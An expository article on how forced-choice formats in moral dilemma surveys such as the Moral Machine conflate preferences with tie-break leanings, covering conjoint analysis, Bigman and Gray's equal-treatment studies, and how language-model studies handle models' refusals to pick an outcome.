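# Forced Choice, Equal-Treatment Options and Refusals in Moral Dilemma Studies of People and Language Models

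## Moral dilemma surveys and the answers they allow

In a moral dilemma survey, researchers describe a situation in which every option harms someone and ask people which they would choose. These dilemmas descend from the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967. Many recent ones concern self-driving cars.

In a typical item, the brakes of a self-driving car have failed, and the car will kill a woman if it stays on course or a man if it swerves. The respondent must pick one. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) call this the gender dilemma in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*. They criticise earlier studies for accepting only the two outcomes as answers, a format known as forced choice.

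A respondent who picks "swerve" has chosen, from two available answers, the one in which the woman lives. The researcher cannot tell from this choice alone whether the respondent believes that women should live at the expense of men, and much of the published evidence about whose lives people value depends on whether choices like this one reflect that kind of belief.

### The Moral Machine

By far the largest collection of such answers comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several other universities opened to the public in June 2016. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) call it a "serious game" in *The Moral Machine experiment*. A visitor sees two pictures of the same accident, one for each thing the car could do, and clicks one to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" The accident involves two groups of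 one to five characters each. One group dies and the other survives in the first picture, and the second picture reverses their fates. The twenty possible characters include a baby, a pregnant woman, an executive, a homeless person and pets. Visitors can also press a button to read a description of the scene.

Each session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them target six attributes (species, number of victims, age, gender, fitness and social status), with two dilemmas for each. These twelve also randomly vary three other attributes, for nine in total: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The software generates the thirteenth dilemma entirely at random. Some of the nine attributes are personal features, which describe the victims, such as their age or gender. Others are structural features, which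 describe the situation, such as the number of victims or whether the car has to swerve.

Awad and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Participants most strongly favoured saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They only slightly favoured women over men and pedestrians over passengers. Countries fell into three broad clusters that differed in how much weight people gave to several attributes, including age and status. The effect sizes below come from the account of the experiment in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024). Each is an average marginal component effect (AMCE), here the difference between the two sides' chances of survival, averaged over the other attributes.

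| Attribute | Side that visitors favoured | Effect | Place in the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans over pets | 0.58 | Two dilemmas per session |
| Number | More lives over fewer | 0.51 | Two dilemmas per session |
| Age | Young over elderly | 0.49 | Two dilemmas per session |
| Lawfulness | Legal crossers over jaywalkers | 0.35 | Random background |
| Social status | Higher over lower | 0.35 | Two dilemmas per session |
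| Fitness | Fit over less fit | 0.16 | Two dilemmas per session |
| Gender | Women over men | 0.12 | Two dilemmas per session |
| Position | Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | Random background |
| Intervention | Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | Random background |

Visitors to the Moral Machine website selected themselves, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the results as the final word on what a society wants. Even a larger or more representative sample would not make up for the lack of an option to treat victims equally. Visitors could not express agreement with a German government ethics commission, which proposed in 2017 that self-driving cars should not distinguish between victims by personal features such as age.

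Awad and his co-authors answer this objection in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). They point out that every scenario varies at least two attributes, so a visitor who thinks age is irrelevant can ignore it and decide on something else. If millions of people had done that, the age effect would have dropped to the bottom of the list. This is right about the totals, but a visitor who ignores age still has to choose an outcome, and the data record whatever they use instead as a preference. Someone who always keeps the car on course because they refuse to rank the victims leaves the same record as someone who thinks swerving is wrong. Awad and his colleagues concede that individuals "had no opportunity to explicitly express this preference for equality".

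### What one forced answer can hide

Go back to the respondent who made the car swerve, so that the man died. At least six states of mind could lie behind that click:

- A strict preference: "Women should be saved before men, and I'd say so every time."
- A weak lean: "I'd slightly rather save her, but if he were a few years younger I'd switch."
- Indifference: "One death is exactly as bad as the other, so I clicked whichever."
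- Indecision: "I can't work out which is worse, and I'd want to think about it for longer."
- A principled objection to choosing by that feature: "Gender shouldn't decide who dies, but the page gave me nothing else to click."
- Inattention: "There was a man in it? I've been clicking the picture on the right."

People often confuse indifference with indecision. An indifferent respondent has concluded that neither option is better, while an undecided one is still thinking. A principled objector may have a definite view about what the car should do, such as draw lots or stay on course whoever is in the way, but none of the available answers expresses it.

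Percentages from forced-choice surveys can combine firm preferences, random choices and faint leanings. If 60 out of 100 respondents save the woman, it could be that 60 firmly favour women and 40 firmly favour men, or that 20 firmly favour women and 80 toss a coin. It could also be that all 100 think gender should not matter, but 60 feel a faint pull towards the woman when forced to choose. A tie-break lean is the side a respondent tends to take under forced choice although they would have asked for equal treatment if they could. Coin-tossers mostly dilute the result, because their choices split evenly. Tie-break leans are worse, since they can all favour the same side and add up to what looks like a public preference.

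Asking people the same question again would identify those who choose at random, because their answers would change about half the time. The Moral Machine is of little use for this check. A session contains two gender dilemmas, and the software draws the twelve targeted dilemmas from roughly 26 million possibilities, so hardly anyone sees the same one twice. Even with repetition, someone who is indifferent but always breaks ties the same way would give the same answers as someone with a strict preference. Distinguishing between them requires a different set of permitted answers.

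It is hard to know how common inattention is among the website's visitors, but a smaller set of studies measured it in their own participants. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) gave similar questions to about 3,000 people from online panels in the United States and Britain, along with three attention checks. One check asked what day yesterday was and what the participant had eaten for breakfast, and another asked whether the questions had concerned a self-driving car or a human driver. More than a fifth of participants (647 people) failed at least one check. In a second study with two checks, 157 of roughly 1,000 failed. It is safer to treat these figures as a high estimate of carelessness than as the share who clicked blindly, because a person can misplace a slider in a test of instructions and still have read the dilemma.

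### The formats researchers use

With two options, all six states produce the same two answers. The simplest change is to add a third. Bigman and Gray randomly assigned people to a version with two answers or one that also offered equal treatment, and asked about one attribute at a time. For age, the three options were that self-driving cars should kill elderly people to save children, kill children to save elderly people, or "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally". When equal treatment was offered, most participants chose it for most attributes. This option accommodates people who object to the choice on principle, though indifferent or undecided people may well select it too.

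The wording of that third answer varies between studies. In their second study, Bigman and Gray replaced it with an instruction to decide whom to kill and whom to save without considering, for example, whether the person is a man or a woman. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman instead used instructions that a programmer could carry out. In their dilemma about a doctor and a homeless person, one version of the third answer has cars alternate between running over one and the other. Someone who dislikes alternation might reject that answer and still think that status should not matter.

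An opt-out lets the respondent decline to judge, with an answer such as "no opinion" or "cannot decide". Neither the Moral Machine nor Bigman and Gray's studies included one. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suggest that some participants might prefer to leave this kind of decision to experts, which a vote for equal treatment does not express. For language models, *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a format with four answers: the first action, the second action, "Equal" (both actions are equally valid or invalid) and "Depends" (it depends, or the respondent cannot decide). In principle, this separates indifference from indecision. However, "Equal" is a judgment about the two actions, while Bigman and Gray's "equally" is an instruction about how to treat the victims. A respondent who believes that gender must not decide who dies therefore has no obvious choice among the four answers.

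A slider offers a scale instead of separate answers. After a session on the Moral Machine, visitors could agree to help the researchers understand their decisions, and those who did saw one slider for each of the nine attributes. The slider for age had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other. Visitors could ask for equal treatment by leaving the handle in the middle, but no text explained what the middle meant, so the same position could also mean "I don't mind" or "I don't know".

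The software also started each handle at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the choices they had just made, instead of in the middle. Awad and colleagues report that more than 99% of the people who saw the page moved at least one slider, which left them with data from 585,531 users. The number who moved a given slider ranged from 190,862, about a third of these users, to 581,496. Users who left a handle in place may have agreed with the estimate or may not have cared to correct it. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair add that people may be reluctant to contradict decisions they made minutes earlier, so even users who moved a handle may have moved it too little.

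Researchers can also add answers that describe new outcomes instead of attitudes. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compares people's choices between two original responses with their choices among four, after adding a compromise and a reframed alternative. Its two experiments had 31 participants in total. This design tests whether people would choose a way out of the dilemma if they had one. It suits everyday conflicts better than the case of a car with no brakes, which is set up to rule out compromise.

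### Putting the items to a language model

Large language models take text as input, so a researcher must first turn the picture into words. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) did this for 50,000 scenarios. In one of them, Case 1 has the car continue through a pedestrian crossing and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman, while a man, a woman and a boy inside the car survive. In Case 2, the car swerves into a concrete barrier, killing the three passengers and sparing the pedestrians. The prompt presents this as a binary question and instructs the model to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2" as the better one for autonomous driving. It also states that the pedestrians were "flouting the law" by crossing on red, a detail that a visitor glancing at a picture might miss.

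Researchers have continued to use this procedure. Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) applied the same prompt to 52 models in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, and Takemoto (2026) extended the approach to 75 model configurations in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*.

Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) stayed closer to the Moral Machine website's routine in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*. They generated their scenarios with the Moral Machine's own code and presented them in sessions of 13, with each session as one continuous conversation. They told the model that it was a self-driving car, that it had to choose, and that it should type only "1" or "2". Takemoto's prompt asks for a judgement about driving policy, so the two prompts pose slightly different questions even when the accident is identical.

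Neither instruction limits a model's answers the way two clickable pictures limit a visitor's, because a model can type anything. It can discuss both sides without choosing one, or refuse to answer, as Meta's Llama 2 did in the study by Vida and colleagues: "I cannot make decisions that result in harm or death to any living being". *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) also reports frequent refusals in initial testing on these dilemmas. A person who objects to the Moral Machine's question can close the page, leaving no decision to count, but a model's refusal is a written reply that researchers have to handle somehow. Takemoto's 2023 study excluded every reply that did not clearly pick a case, while Vida and colleagues repeated the whole session.

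## How weights for age, gender or status are estimated from paired choices

No single answer in the Moral Machine isolates one attribute. A visitor who saves a girl and kills an old man may have chosen based on age or gender, or because the old man was already in the car's path. Researchers separate these influences with conjoint analysis, which estimates the weight of each attribute from many choices between options whose attributes vary at random. Marketing researchers have used versions of it since the early 1970s to learn which product features attract buyers. The Moral Machine team took their version from political science. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) defined the average marginal component effect (AMCE) and showed how to estimate it.

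In one survey, 311 respondents chose between pairs of invented candidates for US president who varied in eight attributes, including age, gender, income and religion. These attributes allowed 186,624 different candidates, and the respondents judged only 1,733 pairs, too few to compare any two particular candidates. The researchers could still estimate how much more often, on average, candidates were chosen when they were 36 instead of 75.

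### From clicks to a difference in probabilities

These estimates rely mainly on random assignment. If software draws the attributes at random, then over many dilemmas women stand in the car's path, ride in the car and cross on red as often as men do. If respondents still save women more often, those other attributes can't explain the difference.

Each answer becomes two rows of data, one for each group of potential victims. The researcher enters a 1 for the group that the respondent saved and a 0 for the other. Five gender dilemmas from one imaginary respondent might look like this:

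| Dilemma | In the car's path | Respondent's choice | Woman's row | Man's row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woman | Swerve | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Man | Stay on course | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Woman | Stay on course | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Man | Stay on course | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | Man | Swerve | 0 | 1 |

The woman lives in 60% of these dilemmas and the man in 40%, a difference of 0.20 in favour of women. Five dilemmas are far too few for the random draws to balance out, but with enough of them, that difference is the estimate of the AMCE for gender. The same clicks also count towards other attributes. This respondent kept the car on course three times out of five, so the estimate for staying on course is also 0.20. The rows don't record which attribute, if either, the respondent had in mind.

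Hainmueller and colleagues define the AMCE for any number of attributes:

$$\text{AMCE}(t_1,t_0)=\sum_{a,\,b}\mathbb{E}\left[Y_i(t_1,a,b)-Y_i(t_0,a,b)\right]p(a,b)$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_0$ are two levels of one attribute, such as a rich and a poor candidate. The symbol $a$ stands for everything else about that candidate, and $b$ for the opponent. $Y_i$ is 1 if respondent $i$ would choose the candidate and 0 otherwise, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over respondents, and $p(a,b)$ is the frequency of each combination. To calculate this by hand, one would count how many people choose a rich candidate over an opponent, then subtract how many choose an otherwise identical poor candidate over the same opponent. One would repeat this for every combination of the other attributes and average the differences.

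Nobody can observe all these differences directly, because each respondent sees only a few of the possible pairs. Random assignment gets round the problem. If the attribute varies independently of everything else, the researcher can subtract one average from another:

$$\widehat{\text{AMCE}}=\frac{\text{times chosen with } t_1}{n_1}-\frac{\text{times chosen with } t_0}{n_0}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of rows with each level. A linear regression of the 0s and 1s on the attribute gives the same figure. The margin of error needs more care, because the two rows of a pair mirror each other and answers from the same person tend to be alike.

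Conjoint analysis doesn't require forced choice. In the candidate survey, respondents also rated each candidate from 1 to 7 and could give both the same rating. Hainmueller and colleagues favour the forced question for candidates because it resembles a ballot, on which a voter has one vote. The analogy fits the car, which has to hit someone, better than a survey respondent, who may think the choice should not depend on who the victims are.

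### The assumptions and the Moral Machine

The subtraction gives an unbiased estimate only if, among other conditions, earlier dilemmas don't affect later answers. This condition fails if a respondent saves the woman in one dilemma and then, to be fair, saves the man in the next. It may also fail when someone returns to the Moral Machine, because the website ends each session by showing visitors which character they spared most and which they sacrificed most. Researchers can check for carryover by comparing answers to the first dilemma with answers to later ones.

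Another assumption is that swapping the order of the two options would not change anyone's choice. Researchers can partly check this too, by estimating the effects separately for each position and seeing whether they differ.

The remaining requirement is random assignment. Respondents' views must be unrelated to the attributes they are shown, and every combination under study must have some chance of appearing. The simple subtraction also requires the attribute to vary independently of the competing option. The Moral Machine's gender dilemmas do not meet this requirement because they set women against men, so the gender of one group determines the gender of the other. Its gender effect is easiest to read as the share of these dilemmas in which visitors saved the women minus the share in which they saved the men.

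Awad and colleagues report an age effect of 0.49 with a standard error of only 0.0008. The standard error measures only sampling error, so millions more visitors could reduce it further without helping to explain why people clicked as they did.

The averages also depend on the mix of dilemmas. Awad and colleagues report separate effects for one, two, three and four extra lives, and their overall figure for the number of victims roughly matches the effect for two. A different mix could have produced a different overall figure from the same visitors. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend weighting every combination equally by default, and warn that researchers could choose weights that exaggerate an effect. In *Discussion*, conference slides on the method, Imai (2020) tells researchers not to use equal weights without justification. The mix is irrelevant only if attributes don't interact, for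 example if gender counts for just as much when the victims are jaywalking as when they are not.

### Three populations with the same AMCE

Suppose that a survey sets women against men in every dilemma and respondents save the women 60% of the time. The gender AMCE is 0.60 minus 0.40, or 0.20. At least three quite different populations would produce it:

| Population | Women saved | AMCE | People who favour the same gender in two independent dilemmas |
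|---|---|---|---|
| 20% always save women, 80% toss a coin | 60% | 0.20 | 60% |
| Everyone saves women 60% of the time | 60% | 0.20 | 52% |
| 60% always save women, 40% always save men | 60% | 0.20 | 100% |

A policymaker who saw only the AMCE could not tell the coin-tossing population from the divided one. In the first, four in five people have no preference, while in the second everyone has a firm one and two in five would object to a car that saved women first.

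Each respondent gets a score from −1 (always saves men) to +1 (always saves women), with 0 for someone who saves each equally often. The AMCE is the average score. An AMCE of 0.20 could mean that a fifth of respondents always save women and the rest score 0, that everyone scores +0.20, or that 60% always save women and 40% always save men. The AMCE therefore combines how many people hold a preference with how reliably it decides their answers.

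If everyone answers equally many dilemmas, the Moral Machine's gender effect, an average score of 0.12, means that at least 12% of visitors favour women more often than not, because nobody can score above +1. The true share could be anywhere from 12% to 100%. For age, the same reasoning gives a minimum of 49%.

A second gender dilemma would distinguish the three populations if nothing else changed, as the last column of the table shows. In the Moral Machine, other features of the dilemma also change, so someone who always keeps the car on course may save a woman in one dilemma and a man in the next, and appear to be choosing by coin toss.

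Splitting the sample by demographics doesn't solve the problem either. Awad and colleagues analysed responses from 492,921 visitors who had filled in a survey about themselves, and found that both men and women favoured female characters on average, women more strongly. A large minority of either group could still have favoured male characters.

Hainmueller and colleagues consider it a strength that their estimate is valid however respondents decide, whether they weigh every attribute or follow a rule of thumb. For the same reason, researchers can't tell from the estimate which method respondents used.

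### Whether a positive AMCE means that a majority agrees

Political scientists often read a positive AMCE for women as a sign that most people prefer women. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that it can point the other way, even when every respondent is perfectly rational. Imai reproduces their example of five voters who rank four candidates:

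| Rank | Three voters | Two voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male Republican | Female Democrat |
| 2 | Female Republican | Female Republican |
| 3 | Male Democrat | Male Democrat |
| 4 | Female Democrat | Male Republican |

The three voters on the left prefer a man to a woman of the same party, but they care more about party and will vote for a Republican woman over a Democratic man. The other two prefer any woman to any man. If every candidate runs against every other, men win 14 of the 30 votes they could have won and women win 16 of their 30. The AMCE for men is therefore 14/30 − 16/30 = −1/15, although three of the five voters prefer men to women of the same party.

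The same thing could happen in a survey about cars, with whether the pedestrian is crossing legally taking the place of party. Three respondents might save the legal crosser first and use gender only to break ties, in favour of men, while two others always save women. The survey results would show a preference for saving women.

Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto defend the AMCE as an average difference in vote share. Read this way, the example is not paradoxical, because men in it receive fewer votes. Imai concludes that both sides describe the AMCE correctly and disagree only about whether it is useful for studying elections.

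The defence works for elections, because candidates care about vote shares, but it applies poorly to moral dilemmas, which would not be settled by a vote each time. A regulator deciding whether cars may distinguish by gender would want to know how many people support allowing it. Imai notes that researchers can estimate the share of people who prefer a given attribute, but only by modelling individual preferences. For such a model, a Moral Machine session provides only two answers per visitor that target gender.

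### Preferences or chances of selection

Researchers use forced-choice conjoint experiments to learn either what respondents prefer or how an attribute changes an option's chances of selection. In *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, Ganter (2021) argues that the average marginal component effect (AMCE) suits only the second purpose, because it mixes preferences with the effects of which options were competing.

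If respondents save a woman over a man 60% of the time, and software draws each victim's gender independently with equal odds, half of the women face another woman. One woman lives and one dies in each of those pairs whatever the respondent chooses, so women in them survive half the time. Across all pairs, women survive 55% of the time and men 45%, so the AMCE, the difference between these rates, is 0.10. In a survey that always pairs a woman with a man, the same respondents would produce an AMCE of 0.20.

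Ganter proves that under this kind of independent, uniform drawing, the AMCE of a two-level attribute cannot exceed 0.5. The Moral Machine's species effect is 0.58, which is possible only because its design sets humans against pets far more often than independent drawing would. Comparing its results with another study's therefore requires checking how that study paired its victims, because a difference in design could be mistaken for a difference in values.

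Ganter proposes the average component preference, which uses only pairs that differ in the attribute and measures how far choices depart from 50%. In the example, it is +0.10 for women and −0.10 for men under either design, so the dilution is gone. But it is also an average over people, so all three populations in the earlier table would still get the same +0.10.

The confusion Ganter describes is widespread. Ganter reviewed 61 forced-choice conjoint articles in six political science journals and found that none had a research question purely about chances of selection, yet almost all reported AMCEs or figures derived from them.

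### Can a respondent simply ignore age?

In their reply, Awad and colleagues argue in their defence that visitors could have ignored age. This defence depends on what those visitors used to decide instead. The original Moral Machine paper mentions one possible rule, "let the car always go onward".

Someone who follows that rule through 100 age dilemmas saves the young about 50 times and the elderly about 50 times, because the software decides at random which group is in the car's path. Their choices therefore contribute nothing to the age effect. Tossing a coin would have the same result. The defence holds for anyone who consistently follows a rule that is unrelated to age and always gives an answer.

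Even then, the published age effect of 0.49 is consistent with more than a million people ignoring age. That would be the result if 51% of the roughly 2.3 million visitors followed such rules and the other 49% always saved the young. For the effect to fall to 0.06, the weakest of the nine, 94% would have to ignore age. Awad and colleagues are right that "millions" of such visitors would have made the age preference disappear, but nearly all visitors would have had to ignore age for that to happen.

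The effect of staying on course gives some evidence of how many visitors followed the rule that Awad and colleagues mention, of always keeping the car on course. If some visitors followed it and the rest didn't care about swerving, the effect would equal the share who followed it. The effect was 0.06, so either few visitors followed the rule or others who preferred to swerve offset their choices. Coin-tossing would not produce such an effect, so the data can't rule out that some visitors chose that way.

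Some rules also leave cases undecided. A visitor who always saves the greater number can't apply that rule when the groups are the same size, and one who always protects legal crossers can't choose that way when everybody is crossing legally. They then have to decide on some other basis, and may use age because the picture shows it.

The defence fails altogether for people who would ask for equal treatment if the page allowed it but, with no rule to use instead, lean towards one side. If such a visitor, choosing between a child and an old woman, saves the child 85 times out of 100, their score is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. If 70% of visitors were like this and the rest tossed coins, the age effect would be 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. This again matches the published figure, although no visitor in this example believes that cars should favour the young.

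More generally, if a share $s$ of respondents always save the young, a share $\ell$ have a tie-break lean towards the young with an average score of $\lambda$, and the rest ignore age, then

$$\text{AMCE}_{\text{age}} = s + \ell\lambda$$

Awad and colleagues' defence assumes that $\ell$ or $\lambda$ is close to zero, so that people who reject age as a reason also keep it from influencing their clicks. Forced-choice data contain only the sum, so to find $s$ a researcher has to let people say that they want equal treatment, or include ties in the statistical model of their choices.

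## What people choose when they may ask for equal treatment

In April 2019, Bigman and Gray randomly assigned people in the United States and Britain to a survey with or without an equal-treatment answer. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar opinions, so any large difference between their answers should come from the extra option.

### One survey in two versions

Bigman and Gray recruited 3,003 people through Prolific, an online panel. They aimed to match each country's population on age, gender and ethnicity, but loosened the age targets after a few days and ended up with 328 Americans in the oldest group instead of 467. Following a preregistered plan, they excluded the 647 people who failed an attention check. Removing four empty responses left 2,352 people, of whom 1,129 were offered two answers and 1,223 were offered three.

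Each person answered eight questions, one for each of the Moral Machine's attributes except species. In the two-answer version, 87.7% said cars should save women and kill men, 96.1% said they should save children over elderly people, and 99.6% said they should save the larger group. When a third answer allowed equal treatment, 97.9% chose it for men and women.

Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair give the matching figures for age and number from the study's supplementary tables. For age, 77.3% chose equal treatment, 22.2% saved the children and 0.5% saved the elderly. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about the number of victims: 60.0% saved more lives, 39.7% chose equal treatment and 0.3% saved fewer.

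Bigman and Gray's two-answer results show preferences in the same direction as the Moral Machine's but far stronger, though they describe the two sets of results as a close match. The Moral Machine's gender effect of 0.12 means that visitors saved the women in about 56% of gender dilemmas, compared with 87.7% in Bigman and Gray's study. For age, the figures are roughly 75% and 96.1%. The gap is probably because Bigman and Gray's respondents had only one attribute to consider, whereas visitors to the Moral Machine website could also see who was crossing on red and which way the car was heading.

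### How supporters of equal treatment answer when forced

Nobody saw both versions of the survey, so Bigman and Gray could not compare a person's forced answer with the one that person would have given if equal treatment had been an option. Random assignment still lets us work out how supporters of equal treatment, as a group, must have answered when they had only two options.

In the version with three answers, about 98 of every 100 people wanted cars to treat men and women equally, and two took a side. Every 100 people in the version with two answers should also include about 98 who want equal treatment, but they had no way to say so. About 88 of these 100 saved the women. At most two of those 88 would have taken a side anyway, so at least about 86 would have chosen equal treatment if they could.

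To do this with the exact percentages, let $F$ be the share of respondents who save women when forced and $e$ the share who choose equal treatment when they can. Let $w$ be the share who would turn down equal treatment and who save women when forced. The proportion of equal-treatment supporters who save women when forced is then

$$q=\frac{F-w}{e}$$

Here $F$ is 0.877 and $e$ is 0.979. Only 2.1% of people turned down equal treatment, so $w$ lies between 0 and 0.021, which puts $q$ between 0.874 and 0.896. Sampling error widens that range by about two percentage points at each end. If everyone who chooses equal treatment had tossed a coin when forced to choose, $q$ would be close to 0.5. At most about a quarter of them could have done so, and that would require all the others to have saved women.

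The same calculation works for age and number if we assume that people who take a side when they could choose equal treatment would take the same side when forced to pick one.

| Question | Favoured side, two answers | Favoured side, three answers | Equal treatment, three answers | Equal-treatment supporters who take the favoured side when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 87.7% | At most 2.1% | 97.9% | 87–90% |
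| Children or elderly people | 96.1% | 22.2% | 77.3% | 96% |
| More or fewer lives | 99.6% | 60.0% | 39.7% | Almost 100% |

The tie-break leans in the last column are very strong. They also allow a forced-choice effect to be split into the two terms of $s+\ell\lambda$. For age, the two-answer version produced a gap of 92.2 points in favour of children (96.1 minus 3.9). Of those points, 21.7 come from people who favour children even when they could ask for equal treatment, less the few who favour the elderly, and the other 70.5 come from tie-break leans. For gender, at most 2.1 of the 75.4 points come from people who would ask for a rule that favours women. For the number of victims, by contrast, 59.7 of the 99.2 points come from people who would choose to save more lives even with equal treatment on offer.

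These results depend on the two groups being comparable, and one attention check gives a small reason to doubt that they were. It asked people whether they had been able to choose equal treatment, so the correct answer depended on which version they had seen. If that check was harder for people offered only two answers, Bigman and Gray may have excluded more of them. The two-answer group did end up with 94 fewer people, although a random split would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty. In the worst case, the exclusions removed 94 extra people from the two-answer group, all of whom would have saved men. The share saving women would then fall from 88% to 81%, and supporters of equal treatment would still have saved women at least 80% of the time.

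This greatly strengthens Bigman and Gray's case against the Moral Machine. Researchers using a forced-choice survey could report that seven in eight people want cars to save women over men, when only about one in fifty would ask for any rule based on gender. Bigman and Gray imagine a Moral Machine that makes people choose between black and white victims. The totals might well reveal a racial bias, but this would not mean that people want racist cars on the road. They think the same reasoning applies to gender, age and status.

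The results also give Awad and his co-authors some support, because the forced answers were not random. In their original paper, they warned policymakers who give children no special status to expect a strong backlash the first time a self-driving car sacrifices children. Study 1 didn't measure reactions to accidents, but the warning is easier to believe if 96% of the people who ask for equal treatment would save the child when forced to choose.

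The result is also weaker evidence than it may seem against their argument that visitors could ignore an attribute. Bigman and Gray's respondents could not ignore gender, because the question gave them nothing else to decide by. If Moral Machine visitors had held the same views equally strongly, they would have saved women about 88% of the time instead of 56%. Either the visitors held different views, or much of the preference for saving women disappeared when they had something else to decide by, as the argument predicts. The preference for saving the young shrank less, and visitors still saved them about three times out of four.

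### An option that doesn't mention killing

The equal-treatment answer in Study 1 had an advantage unrelated to fairness, because it didn't mention killing, while the other two answers stated whom the car would kill. Awad and colleagues point this out in their reply and offer an opposite wording they consider equally valid, that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They give no data on how many people would choose this version, but surely fewer would. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair add that some respondents may have assumed that equal treatment meant nobody would die.

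Bigman and Gray had anticipated the problem. In July 2019 they ran Study 2, which gave every participant three possible answers. The third was the reworded option, to decide whom to kill without considering the feature in question. They recruited 1,004 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and after similar exclusions analysed answers from 843 Americans.

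Large majorities still chose equal treatment for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). For age, 61.1% chose it and 38.8% preferred to save the young. For the number of victims, only 17.9% chose it and 81.6% preferred to save more lives. The figures for fewer and more lives are swapped in the supplementary table, an error that Bigman confirmed to Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair. For lawfulness, 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law, whereas equal treatment had been the most common answer in Study 1.

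Awad and colleagues compare the two studies and calculate that the new wording reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on four of the eight questions. (The journal version of their reply misstates this as a fall "by 16 percentage points to 27%".) Support fell by 16 points on the question about age and 22 on the number of victims, but by only 5 on gender.

Some of that drop may come from differences between the samples rather than the wording. Study 1 used samples that roughly matched the populations of two countries, while Study 2 used a convenience sample of Americans from a different website. Bigman and Gray did not randomly assign people to the two wordings, so nobody can separate the effect of the new phrase from the effect of asking different people.

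The wording of the equal-treatment option also changed, along with the word "kill". Treating the lives of a small group and a large group equally could mean giving each person's life the same value, which is a reason to save the larger group, but deciding without considering the numbers can't mean that. Some of the people who chose equal treatment on this question in Study 1 may have wanted to save more lives, which would also explain why almost everyone who chose it would save the larger group when forced to choose between the groups.

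The objection therefore affects how many people support equal treatment, much more for age than for gender, but it has little effect on whom those supporters would save if forced to choose. Combining Study 2's percentages with Study 1's forced answers suggests that they would still save women 87 to 95% of the time and children about 94% of the time, though this is a rough check because the samples differ. The make-up of the age effect does change. People who would favour children even if they could ask for equal treatment account for about a quarter of the forced-choice gap with the original wording and about two-fifths with the new wording.

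### A choice between two cars

In Study 3, Bigman and Gray asked Americans from Mechanical Turk which of two self-driving cars should be allowed on the road. They recruited 1,009 people and excluded 16 who failed an attention check, leaving 993. One car decided by structural features alone, for example by saving more people and preferring inaction to action. The other also considered personal features, such as age, gender and status. The car that ignored personal features received 89.9% of the votes.

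This avoids the problem with "kill", because both cars decide who lives by stated criteria and neither description promises equal treatment. However, respondents had to accept or reject age, gender and status together, so neither car matched the view of someone who wanted to save children but not executives. In Study 2, almost four in ten people preferred to save the young. If everyone with that view had voted for the car that used personal features, it would have received far more than 10.1% of the votes.

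Study 3 is thus good evidence that people reject the combination as a whole, but weak evidence about age alone. It also forced a choice, since respondents who wanted neither car on the road could not say so. Bigman and Gray make much the same complaint about the Moral Machine.

Bigman and Gray argue that a car could, for practical purposes, value lives equally by ignoring features such as gender and age or by not detecting them, so their conclusion does not require cars to have a sense of fairness. They add that this was closer to what the technology could do when they wrote.

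### Judging a policy and judging an accident

Awad and colleagues also argue that Bigman and Gray gave people a different task. Visitors to the Moral Machine judged particular accidents in which several attributes competed, so their choices show how much weight they gave each attribute relative to the others. Bigman and Gray asked about general policies, one attribute at a time. Someone who wants cars to favour both children and people who cross legally can say so in two separate answers, but those answers don't show what that person would want when a car must choose between a child crossing on red and an adult crossing legally.

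They draw no firm conclusion about which task better reflects what people want. The two methods may measure the same stable preferences in different ways. Or people may not yet have settled views about self-driving cars, in which case the methods bring out different preferences that conflict with each other.

The tasks differ, as the gap between 56% and 87.7% for saving women suggests, and this limits what Study 1 can establish about the Moral Machine's visitors. But it can't explain the result within Study 1, because both groups there answered policy questions about one attribute at a time. The only planned difference between the groups was the third answer, and most people who were offered it favored neither gender.

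Social desirability, the tendency to give whichever answer sounds respectable, is a harder objection to answer. Awad and colleagues list it among the limitations of asking about equality directly, though they acknowledge that other methods share the problem. The discrimination is obvious when people are asked whether cars should kill the poor to save the rich, but a respondent shown a picture of a crash can favour an executive without endorsing a rule about status.

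Support for equal treatment was highest for gender and lower for age. Some people may have chosen it to appear unprejudiced, since taking sides on gender might sound most like prejudice, while saving a child sounds kind. The pattern fits equally well with people sincerely believing that gender is irrelevant and being less sure about age. Bigman and Gray concede that people who discriminate often say they believe in equality. They see this as a reason not to program the discrimination into cars, and that argument holds even if some of the equality answers were partly for show.

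### What Moral Machine visitors did with the sliders

Awad and his co-authors had also let their own visitors ask for equal treatment, by setting the sliders in the optional survey to the middle. They added this survey four months after launching the website and first reported the slider results in their reply. The number of users who moved at least one slider, 585,531, is about a quarter of the number of visitors in the main data.

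The table compares the most common slider position with the effects from the Moral Machine's forced choices and with Bigman and Gray's first two studies.

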